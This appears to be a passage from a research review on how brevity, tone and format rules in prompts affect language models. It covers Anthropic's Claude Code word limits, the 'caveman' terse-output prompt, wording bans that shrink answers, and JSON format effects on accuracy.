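Without examples, Claude scored only slightly above the 61.9% it got with no working, even though its drafts were nearly twice as long as those it wrote with examples. Lee and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet needs only 18 tokens on average for GSM8K questions, and in their tests it scored 96% with 66 tokens when told to use only numbers or equations. So Claude probably had enough tokens but used them badly. Xu and colleagues suspect that training data contains very little writing of this kind. If so, an operator who invents an unusual format and describes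 it in one line is taking a bigger risk than one who asks for ordinary short answers.

The same rule lowered the GSM8K scores of four models of about three billion parameters or fewer by 8 to 27 points. It did no harm on easier tasks. Both large models tracked a series of coin flips perfectly with five-word steps, and both did better on questions about sports with those steps than with full working.

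For some tasks, the minimum amount of working provably grows with the input. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, studied a simplified model in which only a fixed amount of information from the earlier text can reach each new token. They proved that deciding whether a list of n zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros takes Ω(n) tokens of working, meaning the working must grow at least in proportion to the list, however tersely it is written. They proved similar bounds for finding three numbers with a certain sum and for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

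The proofs apply to the simplified model, but GPT-5.2 behaved in much the same way. Its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, and its accuracy fell sharply when the reasoning budget was too small. It also used considerably more tokens than the bounds require, so its reasoning could still be shortened. A fixed limit may cause an operator no trouble in testing, when inputs are short, but can become too tight once users paste in long ones.

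### Whether the rule reaches hidden reasoning

A style rule can shorten a model's visible answer without shortening its hidden reasoning. This seems to have happened with GPT-5.4 in *CAVEWOMAN*. The researchers couldn't read the hidden reasoning, but the bill included it. On BoolQ, when the model answered in full sentences, its visible response averaged about 56 tokens, while the bill implied about 198. The telegraphic rule shortened the visible part but left the number of billed output tokens almost unchanged, so the hidden part can't have shrunk by much and may have grown. The rule therefore didn't make the model cheaper to use, and the instructions added about 105 input tokens to each question. The model's accuracy changed by no more than 1.2 points on any of the five benchmarks.

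That steady accuracy isn't evidence that hidden reasoning protected the model, because GPT-4o and the Claude models, which were billed only for visible text, kept their accuracy about as well under the telegraphic rule. There is also some doubt about which model this was, since the paper calls it GPT-5.4 but lists it under a version name that belongs to GPT-5 of August 2025. Under the 15-token budget, its GSM8K score fell by 28 points, which shouldn't happen if it could work out the answer in hidden reasoning and then print only a number. However, that condition also capped output at 20 generated tokens, and the cap may have cut into the hidden reasoning even if the instruction did not.

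Token limits left some models without enough room to answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning and answer shared a single limit. At the strictest level, the reasoning used up all 20 tokens, and accuracy fell to almost zero on every benchmark. Kimi-K2.6 had the same problem at the telegraphic level, where the limit was 300 tokens. It returned an empty answer to at least 99% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of their averages. An operator who wants short answers from a reasoning model would do better to ask for them than to lower the token limit.

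Instructions have little effect on a model's reasoning, even when they are explicitly about it. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 maths and science questions, each with one rule for the reasoning, such as a word limit, a particular language or a ban on commas. The models obeyed in 15.6% of cases, compared with 57.3% when they were asked to show their working in the visible answer and the same rules applied there. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was told to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words, but its opening remark, that the user wanted fewer than five words, was already over the limit.

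Compliance varied greatly with the type of rule. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language it was told to use, but none of the six models ever reasoned in capital letters. Compliance also tended to be lower on the harder question sets, where shortening the working would hurt accuracy most, though with only five sets this pattern is suggestive at best. Newer models also differ widely. In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026), GLM-5.2 complied with rules for its reasoning about half the time, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B did so less than 10% of the time.

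A low compliance score doesn't prove that a rule had no effect, because a model that cuts its reasoning from 1,000 words to 300 still breaks an 80-word limit and scores zero. But the rules in *ReasonIF* mentioned the reasoning directly, unlike an ordinary system prompt that asks for "brief responses". Together with GPT-5.4's bills, this makes it likely that most brevity rules shorten what the user sees and leave the hidden working largely unchanged, at least in the models tested.

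Training can shorten hidden reasoning more reliably than a prompt, but it can also reduce accuracy if done crudely. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples of reasoning that obeyed the rules. After a second, longer round, the model kept to word limits 38% of the time, but its overall accuracy fell from 77% to 68%. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the model had adapted too closely to the training examples.

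*Concise-9B* (2026) reports a better result from training aimed at length. The trained version of Qwen3.5-9B used 8,229 tokens of reasoning per problem, compared with 12,643 for the original. About 86% of the reduction came from text that the original wrote after its answer had settled, such as checks that changed nothing. The rest came from the working that led up to the answer. On a set of hard problems, the original got 934 right with its full reasoning, and would have got 866 if cut off at the lengths the trained model used. The trained model got 930, so it had learned to reach some of its answers in fewer steps.

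## Word limits in coding agents

A model answers a benchmark question in a single response, but a coding agent may need dozens of steps to fix one bug. The agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. To repair a failing test, it might write "I'll check what the test expects" and call the tool that opens the file. The software adds the file's contents to the conversation, and the model writes another line and makes an edit. This continues until the tests pass and the model writes a final report. Everything the model writes along the way becomes input for later steps, so a word limit could affect the code as well as the commentary.

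### Four days with a 25-word limit

Anthropic added a word limit to Claude Code, its coding agent, in April 2026 and removed it four days later. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company wanted to shorten the output of its new model, Opus 4.7, which wrote more than its predecessor. Anthropic believes the extra text makes the model smarter on hard problems, but it also uses more tokens. As one remedy, the company added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

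Anthropic tested the word limits internally for several weeks and found no decline on the evaluations it ran. It released them with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and they also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The company was already investigating complaints, which had begun in early March, that Claude Code had got worse. As part of that investigation, it ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

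Anthropic did not publish which evaluation this was, how many tasks it contained or how many other evaluations showed no drop. As with Phare's 17 models, the more tests there are, the more likely one is to show a drop by chance. A drop in two models is less likely to be due to chance, but without a margin of error nobody outside the company can judge how much less. It's also unclear whether the limits alone caused the damage. Anthropic's summary attributes it to them "in combination with other prompt changes", while its fuller account singles them out.

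Anthropic hasn't explained why the limits did harm either. If the evaluation graded code by running tests, as coding benchmarks usually do, the cap on the final report is an unlikely cause, because the model writes the report after finishing the code. The 25-word limit on text between tool calls is then the more likely cause, though it leaves room for a useful note, such as "The test expects UTC, but the parser uses local time. Two other functions call it, so I'll check them first." The limit might have prevented longer plans, or it might have made the model work more hurriedly, with fewer checks. Counting the files the agent read and the tests it ran, with and without the limits, would help distinguish these explanations.

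Anthropic had accidentally revealed the limits two weeks earlier. On 31 March, Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the company had included a debugging file in a public update, which exposed how Claude Code worked. *Steering Behavior Through Prompts*, a guide based on the leaked code, quotes the same two limits, which then applied only to Anthropic's staff. A programmer wrote in a comment beside them that they saved about 1.2% of output tokens compared with asking for concise answers, and that staff would have them first so that Anthropic could measure the effect on quality.

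*What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026) reports that outside users already had a general instruction to "be extra concise", so the April change seems to have tightened an existing brevity rule. If the 1.2% figure still held, Anthropic risked worse code for a very small saving, although the saving may have been larger with a wordier model like Opus 4.7.

The staff version also had instructions that outside users did not get, telling Claude to point out misconceptions in a request and to check that its work ran before reporting success. For larger changes, a second agent tried to break the code. These safeguards could have hidden harm from the word limits while staff were using them, though this is a guess. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version. It also says it will test every system prompt change on a broad set of evaluations for each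 model and release riskier changes gradually.

### Two faults that cut the reasoning

The word limits were introduced about six weeks after the first complaints that spring, so most of the complaints can't have been about them. Anthropic traced the complaints unrelated to the limits to two changes that directly affected Claude's reasoning.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | What it cut |
|---|---|---|
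| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Reasoning before each step |
| Bug in clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Reasoning from earlier steps, in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Visible text |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and the company eventually restored the higher default.

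Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that later steps can build on it. When a user came back after an hour, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of the bug, it instead deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model's input still contained its edits and commands, but not the reasons for them. Users said the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

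The bug was close to an experiment on what the reasoning is for, because it removed the reasoning and left the visible text in place. The visible text evidently didn't make up for the loss. This also suggests that a limit on visible text might do less damage, because the agent still has a record of its plans as long as the hidden reasoning stays in the conversation. Users noticed the loss of reasoning within weeks, whereas Anthropic needed a broader set of evaluations to find the effect of the word limits. The comparison is rough, since the limits lasted only four days and Anthropic published no scores for the other two faults.

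Outside evidence doesn't separate the three causes well. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The lower effort setting could explain both changes at least as well as a word limit.

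InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's finding that brevity instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. This may be a misunderstanding, because the general request for concise answers was there before April, and Anthropic had only announced removing the new limits. The same user wrote a script that interrupted Claude before each edit to counter habits such as not rereading source material, and saw better results. InfoQ takes this as confirmation that the word limits lowered quality, but making an agent check its work could improve results under any prompt.

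### What the caveman prompt changes

Many users also want less text from their agents, mostly to save money. In April 2026, the programmer Julius Brussee released "caveman", a set of instructions for Claude Code and similar agents, advertised as cutting output tokens by 65%. It started as a joke and now has over 100,000 stars, the equivalent of likes, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

According to the original description, which Ecosyste.ms (2026) archived, the model should drop articles, pleasantries and hedging but leave code, technical terms and error messages unchanged. The main example is a question about a part of a web page that keeps redrawing itself. Claude's normal answer explains the likely cause and recommends a fix in 69 tokens, while the caveman answer gives the cause and the fix in 19.

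The two answers are not quite equivalent, though Brussee presents them that way. The normal answer says the problem is "likely" due to a certain habit in the user's code, while the caveman answer states this as fact. The difference is larger in a second example. The long answer says a login check is "most likely" mishandling expiry times and offers to take a look. The short one says the check uses the wrong comparison sign, a specific diagnosis that the long answer doesn't contain. These examples are advertisements, not test results, but they illustrate how a rule against hedging can turn a guess into a statement of fact, a change that the token count doesn't measure.

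By November 2026, Caveman's rules had become more careful. Its documentation now says that the model must never drop "not", "never", "no" or "only", must keep numbers and units exact, and must use full sentences for security warnings and irreversible actions. A rule protecting "only" might have kept the qualifier that was lost in the coffee example. But the documentation still includes the web page example, and the short answer there still lacks "likely".

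According to an earlier version of Caveman's documentation, the 65% figure comes from ten prompts, on which savings ranged from 22% to 87%. The baseline was a model that hadn't been asked to be brief. In November, Brussee published a fairer comparison, using ten programming questions and Claude Opus 5.5. "Ultracave" is a stricter version of the same rules.

| Instruction | Output tokens | Saving |
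|---|---|---|
| None | 6,983 | |
| "Answer concisely." | 4,334 | 38% |
| Caveman | 4,119 | 41% |
| Ultracave | 2,693 | 61% |

A two-word request for concise answers saved nearly as much as caveman did. Brussee acknowledges this, calls such a request the real baseline, and puts caveman's additional saving at 3% for the median question. The sample is tiny, and the table doesn't show whether the answers were right.

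The rules also take up about 1,160 input tokens. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* lists a price for Opus 4.6 output tokens that is five times the price of input tokens, so reading the rules once costs as much as writing 232 tokens. Caveman saved about 21 tokens per question compared with "Answer concisely." Providers charge less for input that the model has recently processed, so the rules become cheaper in a long session, but the two-word instruction costs less for single questions.

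Ultracave saves much more, and its risks are less clear. The strictest mode available when pantheon-org analyzed the project's code abbreviates words and cuts conjunctions. pantheon-org's analysis, *juliusbrussee-caveman*, points out that nobody had evaluated whether that mode makes the model leave out correct steps or introduce errors.

### Why the saving shrinks in real coding work

Cavaglione (2026), in *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, used problems from SWE-bench Pro, an automatically graded benchmark of real issues from software projects. Claude Code, running the small Anthropic model Haiku 4.5, attempted 101 of them twice, once with the normal system prompt and once with the caveman prompt added. Nine tasks were defective, which left 92 pairs of runs.

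| | Normal prompt | With caveman |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 86 (93.5%) | 83 (90.2%) |
| Output tokens per task | 15,300 | 13,200 |
| Steps per task | 42 | 39 |
| Cost per task | $0.41 | $0.37 |

Output tokens fell by 14%, far less than 65%, mainly because a coding agent writes little prose. In the transcripts Cavaglione examined, only 13.3% of the normal output was prose. The rest was code, file paths and commands, which caveman does not change. Cutting 65% of the prose would reduce the total by less than 9%.

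Shorter prose seems to explain only part of the 14%. Cavaglione treats the share of prose as the limit on what caveman could save, and concludes that it did about as well as it could. But 9.5% of the output with caveman was still prose, so most of that possible saving was not made. Multiplying these shares by the token counts gives approximate figures for each kind of output.

| Output per task | Normal prompt | With caveman | Difference |
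|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 2,030 | 1,250 | −780 |
| Code and tool calls | 13,270 | 11,950 | −1,320 |

Over 60% of the saving was in code and tool calls. Either the terse agent did less work, which would be a change in behaviour and not just wording, or the two sets of runs differed by chance.

Results varied widely between tasks. The caveman prompt used more tokens than the normal prompt on 34% of tasks, and twice as many on one. On that task, both runs fixed the bug with the same early steps. The normal run stopped after 24 tool calls, but the caveman run kept searching the code and made 69, including an unnecessary edit to a second file. Cavaglione thinks this is a general pattern, and that a model told to be terse uses the effort it saves to explore more.

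A later test makes that doubtful. In *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026), the software company JetBrains ran Claude Code with the newer Sonnet 5 on 86 tasks from another benchmark, SkillsBench. One task cost $8.29 with caveman and $0.33 without it, enough to make the whole caveman run more expensive than the normal one. In an earlier run, however, the same task had cost $3.25 without caveman. On some tasks the agent occasionally takes a long detour whatever the prompt, so a single pair of runs can't show whether the prompt caused the difference.

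JetBrains's first run, a small sample of ten tasks, overstated the saving at 29.5%. The saving was 6.7% when it ran ten tasks three times each, and 8.5% on the full set. The full-set figure is close to the saving expected from shortening the prose alone, although prose may make up a different share of Sonnet 5's output than of Haiku 4.5's. JetBrains forced caveman on for the whole test, so users who let the agent decide when to activate it would probably save less.

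### Whether terse agents write worse code

The agent solved three fewer of the 92 tasks in Cavaglione's test with the caveman prompt than with the normal one. This difference of 3.3 percentage points isn't statistically significant, because the outcomes differed on very few tasks. The agent solved 79 tasks with both prompts, two with neither, seven only with the normal prompt and four only with caveman. If caveman made no difference, the normal prompt would be as likely as caveman to be the one that worked on each of the last 11 tasks, and a split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur about 55% of the time.

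That doesn't show that caveman is safe. With so few informative tasks, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about four. Reliably detecting a loss of 3.3 points would take around 900 pairs.

JetBrains found much the same. Of the 82 tasks it could compare, ten scored lower with caveman, eight scored higher and 64 were tied. Its report correctly concludes that there was no detectable loss of quality. Across both tests, 17 tasks went worse with caveman and 12 went better, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 46% of the time. Neither test was large enough to detect a drop like the 3% that Anthropic reported, so they don't contradict it, but they make a very large loss unlikely, at least for these models and this kind of task.

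Cavaglione draws the stronger conclusion, based on the code itself, that a change of style makes the agent approach a task differently. Of the 79 pairs in which both runs solved the task, only three had identical code changes. The two runs edited the same files in 61% of pairs, but typically only about 35% of the changed lines appeared in both versions.

The style rule may have changed the work, but these figures can't establish that because Cavaglione ran each prompt only once per task. A model picks its words partly at random, and in a task with 40 steps an early difference can affect everything after it. Two runs with the same prompt would therefore also produce different code, and JetBrains saw tasks switch between passing and failing on repeat attempts both with and without caveman. Cavaglione would need to compare two normal runs. If they shared about 35% of their changed lines, caveman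 would have added nothing to the ordinary variation, whereas a 70% overlap would be good evidence that the style rule changed the work.

A more obvious drawback is that users get less commentary from the agent. In Cavaglione's example, the normal agent wrote 20 passages of commentary while producing a 13-line fix, and the caveman agent wrote two. Such commentary lets a user follow what the agent is doing and why, and interrupt it if it has misunderstood. Cavaglione recommends caveman for companies that run thousands of automated jobs a day, but advises individual users not to bother.

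### Anthropic removes most of the prompt

In July 2026 Anthropic made a much larger cut than withdrawing a word limit. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, reports in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that the team removed over 80% of its system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 and found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

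Anthropic deleted rules from the prompt mainly because it had constrained the models too much. One deleted rule told Claude to write no comments (notes for people reading the code) by default, and to keep any comment to "one short line max". Shihipar says that older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic had accepted a rule that was sometimes wrong, since some users want documentation and some complicated code needs a longer explanation. The new prompt asks for code "that reads like the surrounding code", with a similar number of comments.

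The new rule replaces a fixed length for every project with a way for the model to work out the right length for each. Lee and colleagues found that fixed limits on the length of a model's working in maths had the same weakness as the old rule.

Another reason was that instructions conflicted. The team read transcripts of its own sessions and found requests in which one instruction required suitable documentation and another prohibited comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder. A style rule that contradicts another instruction can therefore take up reasoning without shortening anything. An operator may not notice the contradiction, because it arises only when a user asks for something the rule forbids.

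Much of what Anthropic removed was unrelated to style. The team deleted duplicate instructions, as well as examples of tool use, because newer models followed those examples too closely. It moved guidance on code review and verification into separate files that Claude opens when needed. The result therefore doesn't establish that deleting the style rules improved the code, or even that it made no difference, since a small gain from one deletion could have cancelled a small loss from another.

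"No measurable loss" also depends on what the evaluations can measure. The word limits had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed the drop. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the team isn't completely confident that a change to the prompt improves the results. The team first tests whether Claude fixes the bug, then adds tests of behaviour as users complain, for instance when Claude stops partway through a job to ask whether to continue.

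Wu advises people who write prompts to look for exceptions. When the team reviewed its own instructions, it found some that were right about 90% of the time, though the model received them every time. One required Claude always to verify changes to what users see on screen, which made little sense for a quick correction to a few words. Such exceptions are harmless only if the model can recognise them, and Wu said that Anthropic now writes a different system prompt for each model. Older models still get the full version.

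Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises other developers to describe the length they want in relation to the task. Its sample instruction for written documents has no word count and tells Claude to cover the substance and leave out filler and repeated summaries. It also says that examples of the desired style often work better than a list of things to avoid. However, Anthropic still has a general brevity rule in the Opus 5 prompt for its own website and apps.

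## Rules on tone and wording

Word limits and the caveman prompt explicitly call for less text, but rules that don't mention length can also make answers much shorter and less complete. Many operators have such rules, for example to sound professional or to skip the opening pleasantries, and might expect them to change only the wording. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *One Token Away from Collapse*, where they tested rules of this kind and others even less related to content, such as a ban on commas.

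### Eight arbitrary bans

The researchers wrote 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical descriptions, such as "Explain how vaccines work to protect against diseases." They sent each request to a model twice, first on its own and then with an added sentence, such as "Do not use any commas in your response." The added sentence was in the user's message, not in a system prompt. GPT-4o then compared the two answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness. The table shows how far the score fell for four of the seven models.

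| Banned | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 23.5% | 31.0% | 42.1% | 71.0% |
| Colons | 17.0% | 28.3% | 30.4% | 44.3% |
| Semicolons | 12.8% | 25.6% | 32.6% | 41.5% |
| Lists | 2.8% | 16.8% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| The word "the" | 20.4% | 24.2% | 32.0% | 50.7% |
| Five linking words, such as "however" | 16.0% | 22.5% | 27.2% | 36.5% |
| Commas and colons | 35.1% | 31.7% | 41.2% | 71.1% |
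| Commas and lists | 10.9% | 26.6% | 26.7% | 51.0% |
| Average | 17.4% | 25.9% | 31.0% | 48.1% |

The other three models lost between 34.7% and 37.9% on average. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, lost more than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's headline range, 14% to 48%, combines two judges' results, because GPT-4o mini put Mistral's loss at only 14.2%. A third judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked the three models it assessed in the same order. All these percentages are changes in a score. Llama's score under the comma ban fell 31%, from 8.95 to 6.17, but that doesn't mean 31% of the information was lost.

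The comma ban cut Llama's average answer from 685 tokens to 297. The answers also used 41% fewer distinct content words and lost nearly all their headings, bold type and lists. The rule doesn't require these changes, since a writer can avoid most commas by splitting long sentences.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think that post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and please raters, gives it a small set of templates for good answers. If a rule bans a common token that these templates use, the model gives a minimal answer. But banning semicolons, which are rare in ordinary prose, hurt Llama's answers nearly as much as banning commas.

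The combined ban on commas and lists is also hard to explain this way. It is stricter than the ban on commas alone, yet it did less damage to all four models. This is probably because the ban on lists ends with "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs", which tells the model what to produce. Given only a prohibition, the model may treat the request as a writing exercise for which a short answer is enough. The researchers could have tested this with a harmless rule, such as a ban on a word that no answer would contain, but none of their eight rules was like this.

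### What the shorter answers left out

The researchers measured the lost content more directly by having GPT-4o list 11 to 20 factual claims from each normal answer and look for them in the restricted ones. They did this for eight of the requests and three models. On average, the restricted answers contained 49.8% of the claims.

That figure probably overstates the loss, because the researchers didn't compare two normal answers with each other. A model asked twice about the advantages of remote work will not give the same points each time. Under the ban on lists, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than normal and scored only 2.8% lower, but they contained only 59% of the original claims. Much of the loss may therefore be ordinary variation.

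| Model and ban | Length kept | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, lists | 105.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lists | 92.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, commas | 51.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, lists | 69.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, commas | 10.5% | 33.9% |

Llama kept almost as many claims under the comma ban as under the ban on lists, even though the comma ban halved the length of its answers and the ban on lists barely shortened them. Qwen, however, kept only 34% of its claims under the comma ban, compared with 56% under the ban on lists.

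Ten people with graduate-level education in science and technical subjects also rated 960 pairs of answers, without knowing which answer in each pair had followed a ban. They scored the answers that followed a ban lower for comprehensiveness, by 17.4% for Mistral, 27.0% for Llama and 46.9% for Qwen. These drops are close to those in GPT-4o's scores, so the loss isn't just a result of using a model as the judge.

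Their scores for correctness fell much less, by 6.0%, 11.2% and 21.8%. The rating scale marked answers down for oversimplifying as well as for factual errors, so even these drops aren't proof that the restricted answers contained more false statements. The bans mainly caused omissions. That would fit the results of Adeyemi and colleagues. Their telegraphic rule banned "a" and "an" as well as "the", and it hardly changed the accuracy of newer commercial models on benchmark questions.

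### Why grading answers separately hid the loss

Developers often have a model judge grade each answer on its own. When GPT-4o mini graded Llama's answers this way, the bans seemed to lower quality by only 3.5% on average, compared with 23.4% when the same judge saw both answers side by side. For the ban on lists, the judge found no loss when it graded answers separately.

According to Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, a judge given only the short answer has nothing to compare it with. A one-paragraph explanation of vaccines can leave out steps even when every sentence is clear and accurate, and the judge may detect the omission only when it is also given an answer that includes those steps. Citation recall and precision miss omissions for a similar reason.

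This explanation is plausible, but the gap between 3.5% and 23.4% exaggerates the effect because the two judges had different instructions. The judge that graded answers separately gave one grade for informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and was told to ignore formatting. The side-by-side judge scored only comprehensiveness. It was told to give credit for "structured explanation", which puts an answer without lists at a disadvantage, and to use the full scale. To find out how much the side-by-side comparison matters, the researchers would have to ask both judges the same questions.

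### Four rules that operators might use

The researchers also tested four rules modelled on business requirements, since operators are unlikely to ban commas. They ran these tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the same 40 requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Rule | What it told the model | Llama's loss | Qwen's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | Use no exclamation marks or casual language, and stay strictly formal | 12.6% | 20.2% |
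| No opening phrase | Leave out openers such as "Certainly!" and start with the substance | 17.6% | 40.4% |
| Compulsory hedging | Write "may", "might" or "evidence suggests" instead of stating facts directly | 26.4% | 26.8% |
| Plain language | Avoid jargon, acronyms and complex sentences | 33.1% | 50.1% |
| Average | | 22.5% | 34.4% |

The researchers call the plain-language result partly confounded. An answer without technical terms will usually be less detailed, so some loss of detail is part of following the rule. They consider the other three results unconfounded because the rules behind them don't limit length, structure or factual depth.

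This is fair for compulsory hedging, which should make answers slightly longer if anything. It's less convincing for the rule against opening phrases, which cut Qwen's average answer from 448 words to 113. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "Certainly!" triggers the detailed kind of answer learned in training, so removing the phrase also removes the detail. But the paper's examples of normal answers have no such phrase to remove. The Qwen example begins "Vaccines work by stimulating the immune system", and the Llama example opens with a heading. The rule also included an instruction to "start directly" with the first substantive sentence, and the models may have treated this as a request for a short, direct answer.

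### Does the model plan a poorer answer?

The paper's main explanation is that the model settles on a minimal answer before it starts writing, although it could write a full one within the rule. The best evidence comes from letting the model draft freely and then rewrite the draft to fit the rule. Qwen's normal answer about vaccines had 402 words and seven numbered steps. With "the" banned from the start, Qwen wrote one 55-word paragraph. When it rewrote its normal answer without "the", it kept all seven steps and used 323 words.

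The researchers repeated this with ten requests and two bans, one on commas and one on "the". The table shows how much of the normal length remained.

| Model | Ban in the original request | Free draft, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

Llama and Mistral can evidently write long answers without commas or "the". Qwen had more trouble, especially with avoiding commas, and even its rewritten answers without them were only 40% of the normal length. However, the rewrite request also included an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive, which the original request lacked. Adding that instruction to the original request might have recovered much of the length without a second step, but the researchers didn't try it. The table also measures length, and long answers may still be incomplete.

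The researchers also looked for signs of a plan inside the models. As a model reads a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its internal state. They fitted a simple formula to predict the length of the answer from these numbers at the last token of the request, before the model had written anything. They scored the formula with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The best results for five post-trained models ranged from 0.51 to 0.94.

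This is weaker evidence than it looks. Two-thirds of the test requests contained a ban, and the bans made answers much shorter, so a formula that detected only whether a ban was present would predict length quite well. It would also do best on the models that the bans affected most, which is the pattern the paper reports as further support for its explanation. A better test would use only requests with the same ban and predict which of them get the shortest answers.

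Llama normally starts with a heading in bold, but with a ban it starts with a plain sentence, and the two kinds of answer diverge within the first three tokens. This suggests that the ban changes the kind of answer from the start, whether or not the model plans the length.

Finally, the researchers tested base models, which have learned only to predict text and have had no post-training. Under the same eight bans, the base version of Llama lost 8% and Mistral 11%, while Qwen gained 7%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that post-training creates the problem. Post-training probably contributes, but the base models may also have had less to lose, because their normal answers scored only about 6 out of 10, compared with more than 8 for the post-trained versions. Another possibility is that the base models ignored the bans. The paper reports how often the post-trained Llama and Qwen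 obeyed, but not how often the base models did.

Most of the seven models are small, from 2024, or both, and none used hidden reasoning. A reasoning model might avoid the problem by drafting an answer privately before fitting it to the rule, but this study didn't test that.

### Format rules and newer models

There is more evidence about how rules on format affect newer models. An operator may require answers in JSON, a notation that puts each piece of information in a labelled field, so that software can process them. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how such rules affect a model's performance. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in ordinary text and 49% in JSON with prescribed fields. On tasks that only required choosing a category, JSON sometimes improved the results.

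Part of the damage to reasoning came from the order of the JSON fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse at a puzzle that involved joining the last letters of several words when a setting forced it to produce valid JSON. It put the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time, so it answered before working through the puzzle. When models answered in ordinary text first and then converted the answer to the required format, they did almost as well as with no format rule.

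A style rule can have the same effect if it asks for the conclusion first. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, describes a system prompt for an interview-coaching product that had grown to over 60 lines, including the rule "Lead with specifics". Jo asked the model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt that asked for four steps of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 20 trials. With the long prompt, which asked for the same steps, it was right in none or six of 20, depending on the user profile in the prompt. One reply began "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. The result comes from only one question, and the prompts differed in many other ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of that rule.

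*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports the broadest test of format rules. Ten models answered problems in maths, science and logic, with prompts asking for JSON or one of three other formats. The table shows the average change in accuracy when the prompt requested a format but no software enforced it.

| Models | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Six open models | −0.9 to −6.6 |
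| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 |

All six open models, whose weights anyone can download, lost accuracy, but only the oldest of the four closed models, GPT-5 nano, did. For the open models, most of the loss came from the request to use a format. Software that blocked format-breaking tokens usually added little to that loss.

Having the open models answer freely and then convert the answer also helped, significantly improving accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reducing it in two. Hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but reduced it in 11, and it didn't reliably help with writing tasks, where asking for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents, lowered the quality of the text itself.

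Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues contrast the resistance of closed models in *The Format Tax* with their own result for GPT-4o mini, a closed model that lost 31% under the wording bans. The two findings are easier to reconcile than the contrast suggests. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and wasn't one of the four closed models in *The Format Tax*. It is also vulnerable to format rules. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that a detailed JSON format cut its accuracy on hard maths problems from 62% to 34%.

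The studies also measured different things. The three resistant models kept their accuracy on questions with one right answer, which doesn't show that they would write equally complete explanations. GPT-5 nano was the only closed model in the writing test, and its quality score fell by 4.8 points. None of these studies tested whether the newest closed models leave things out when an operator restricts their wording.

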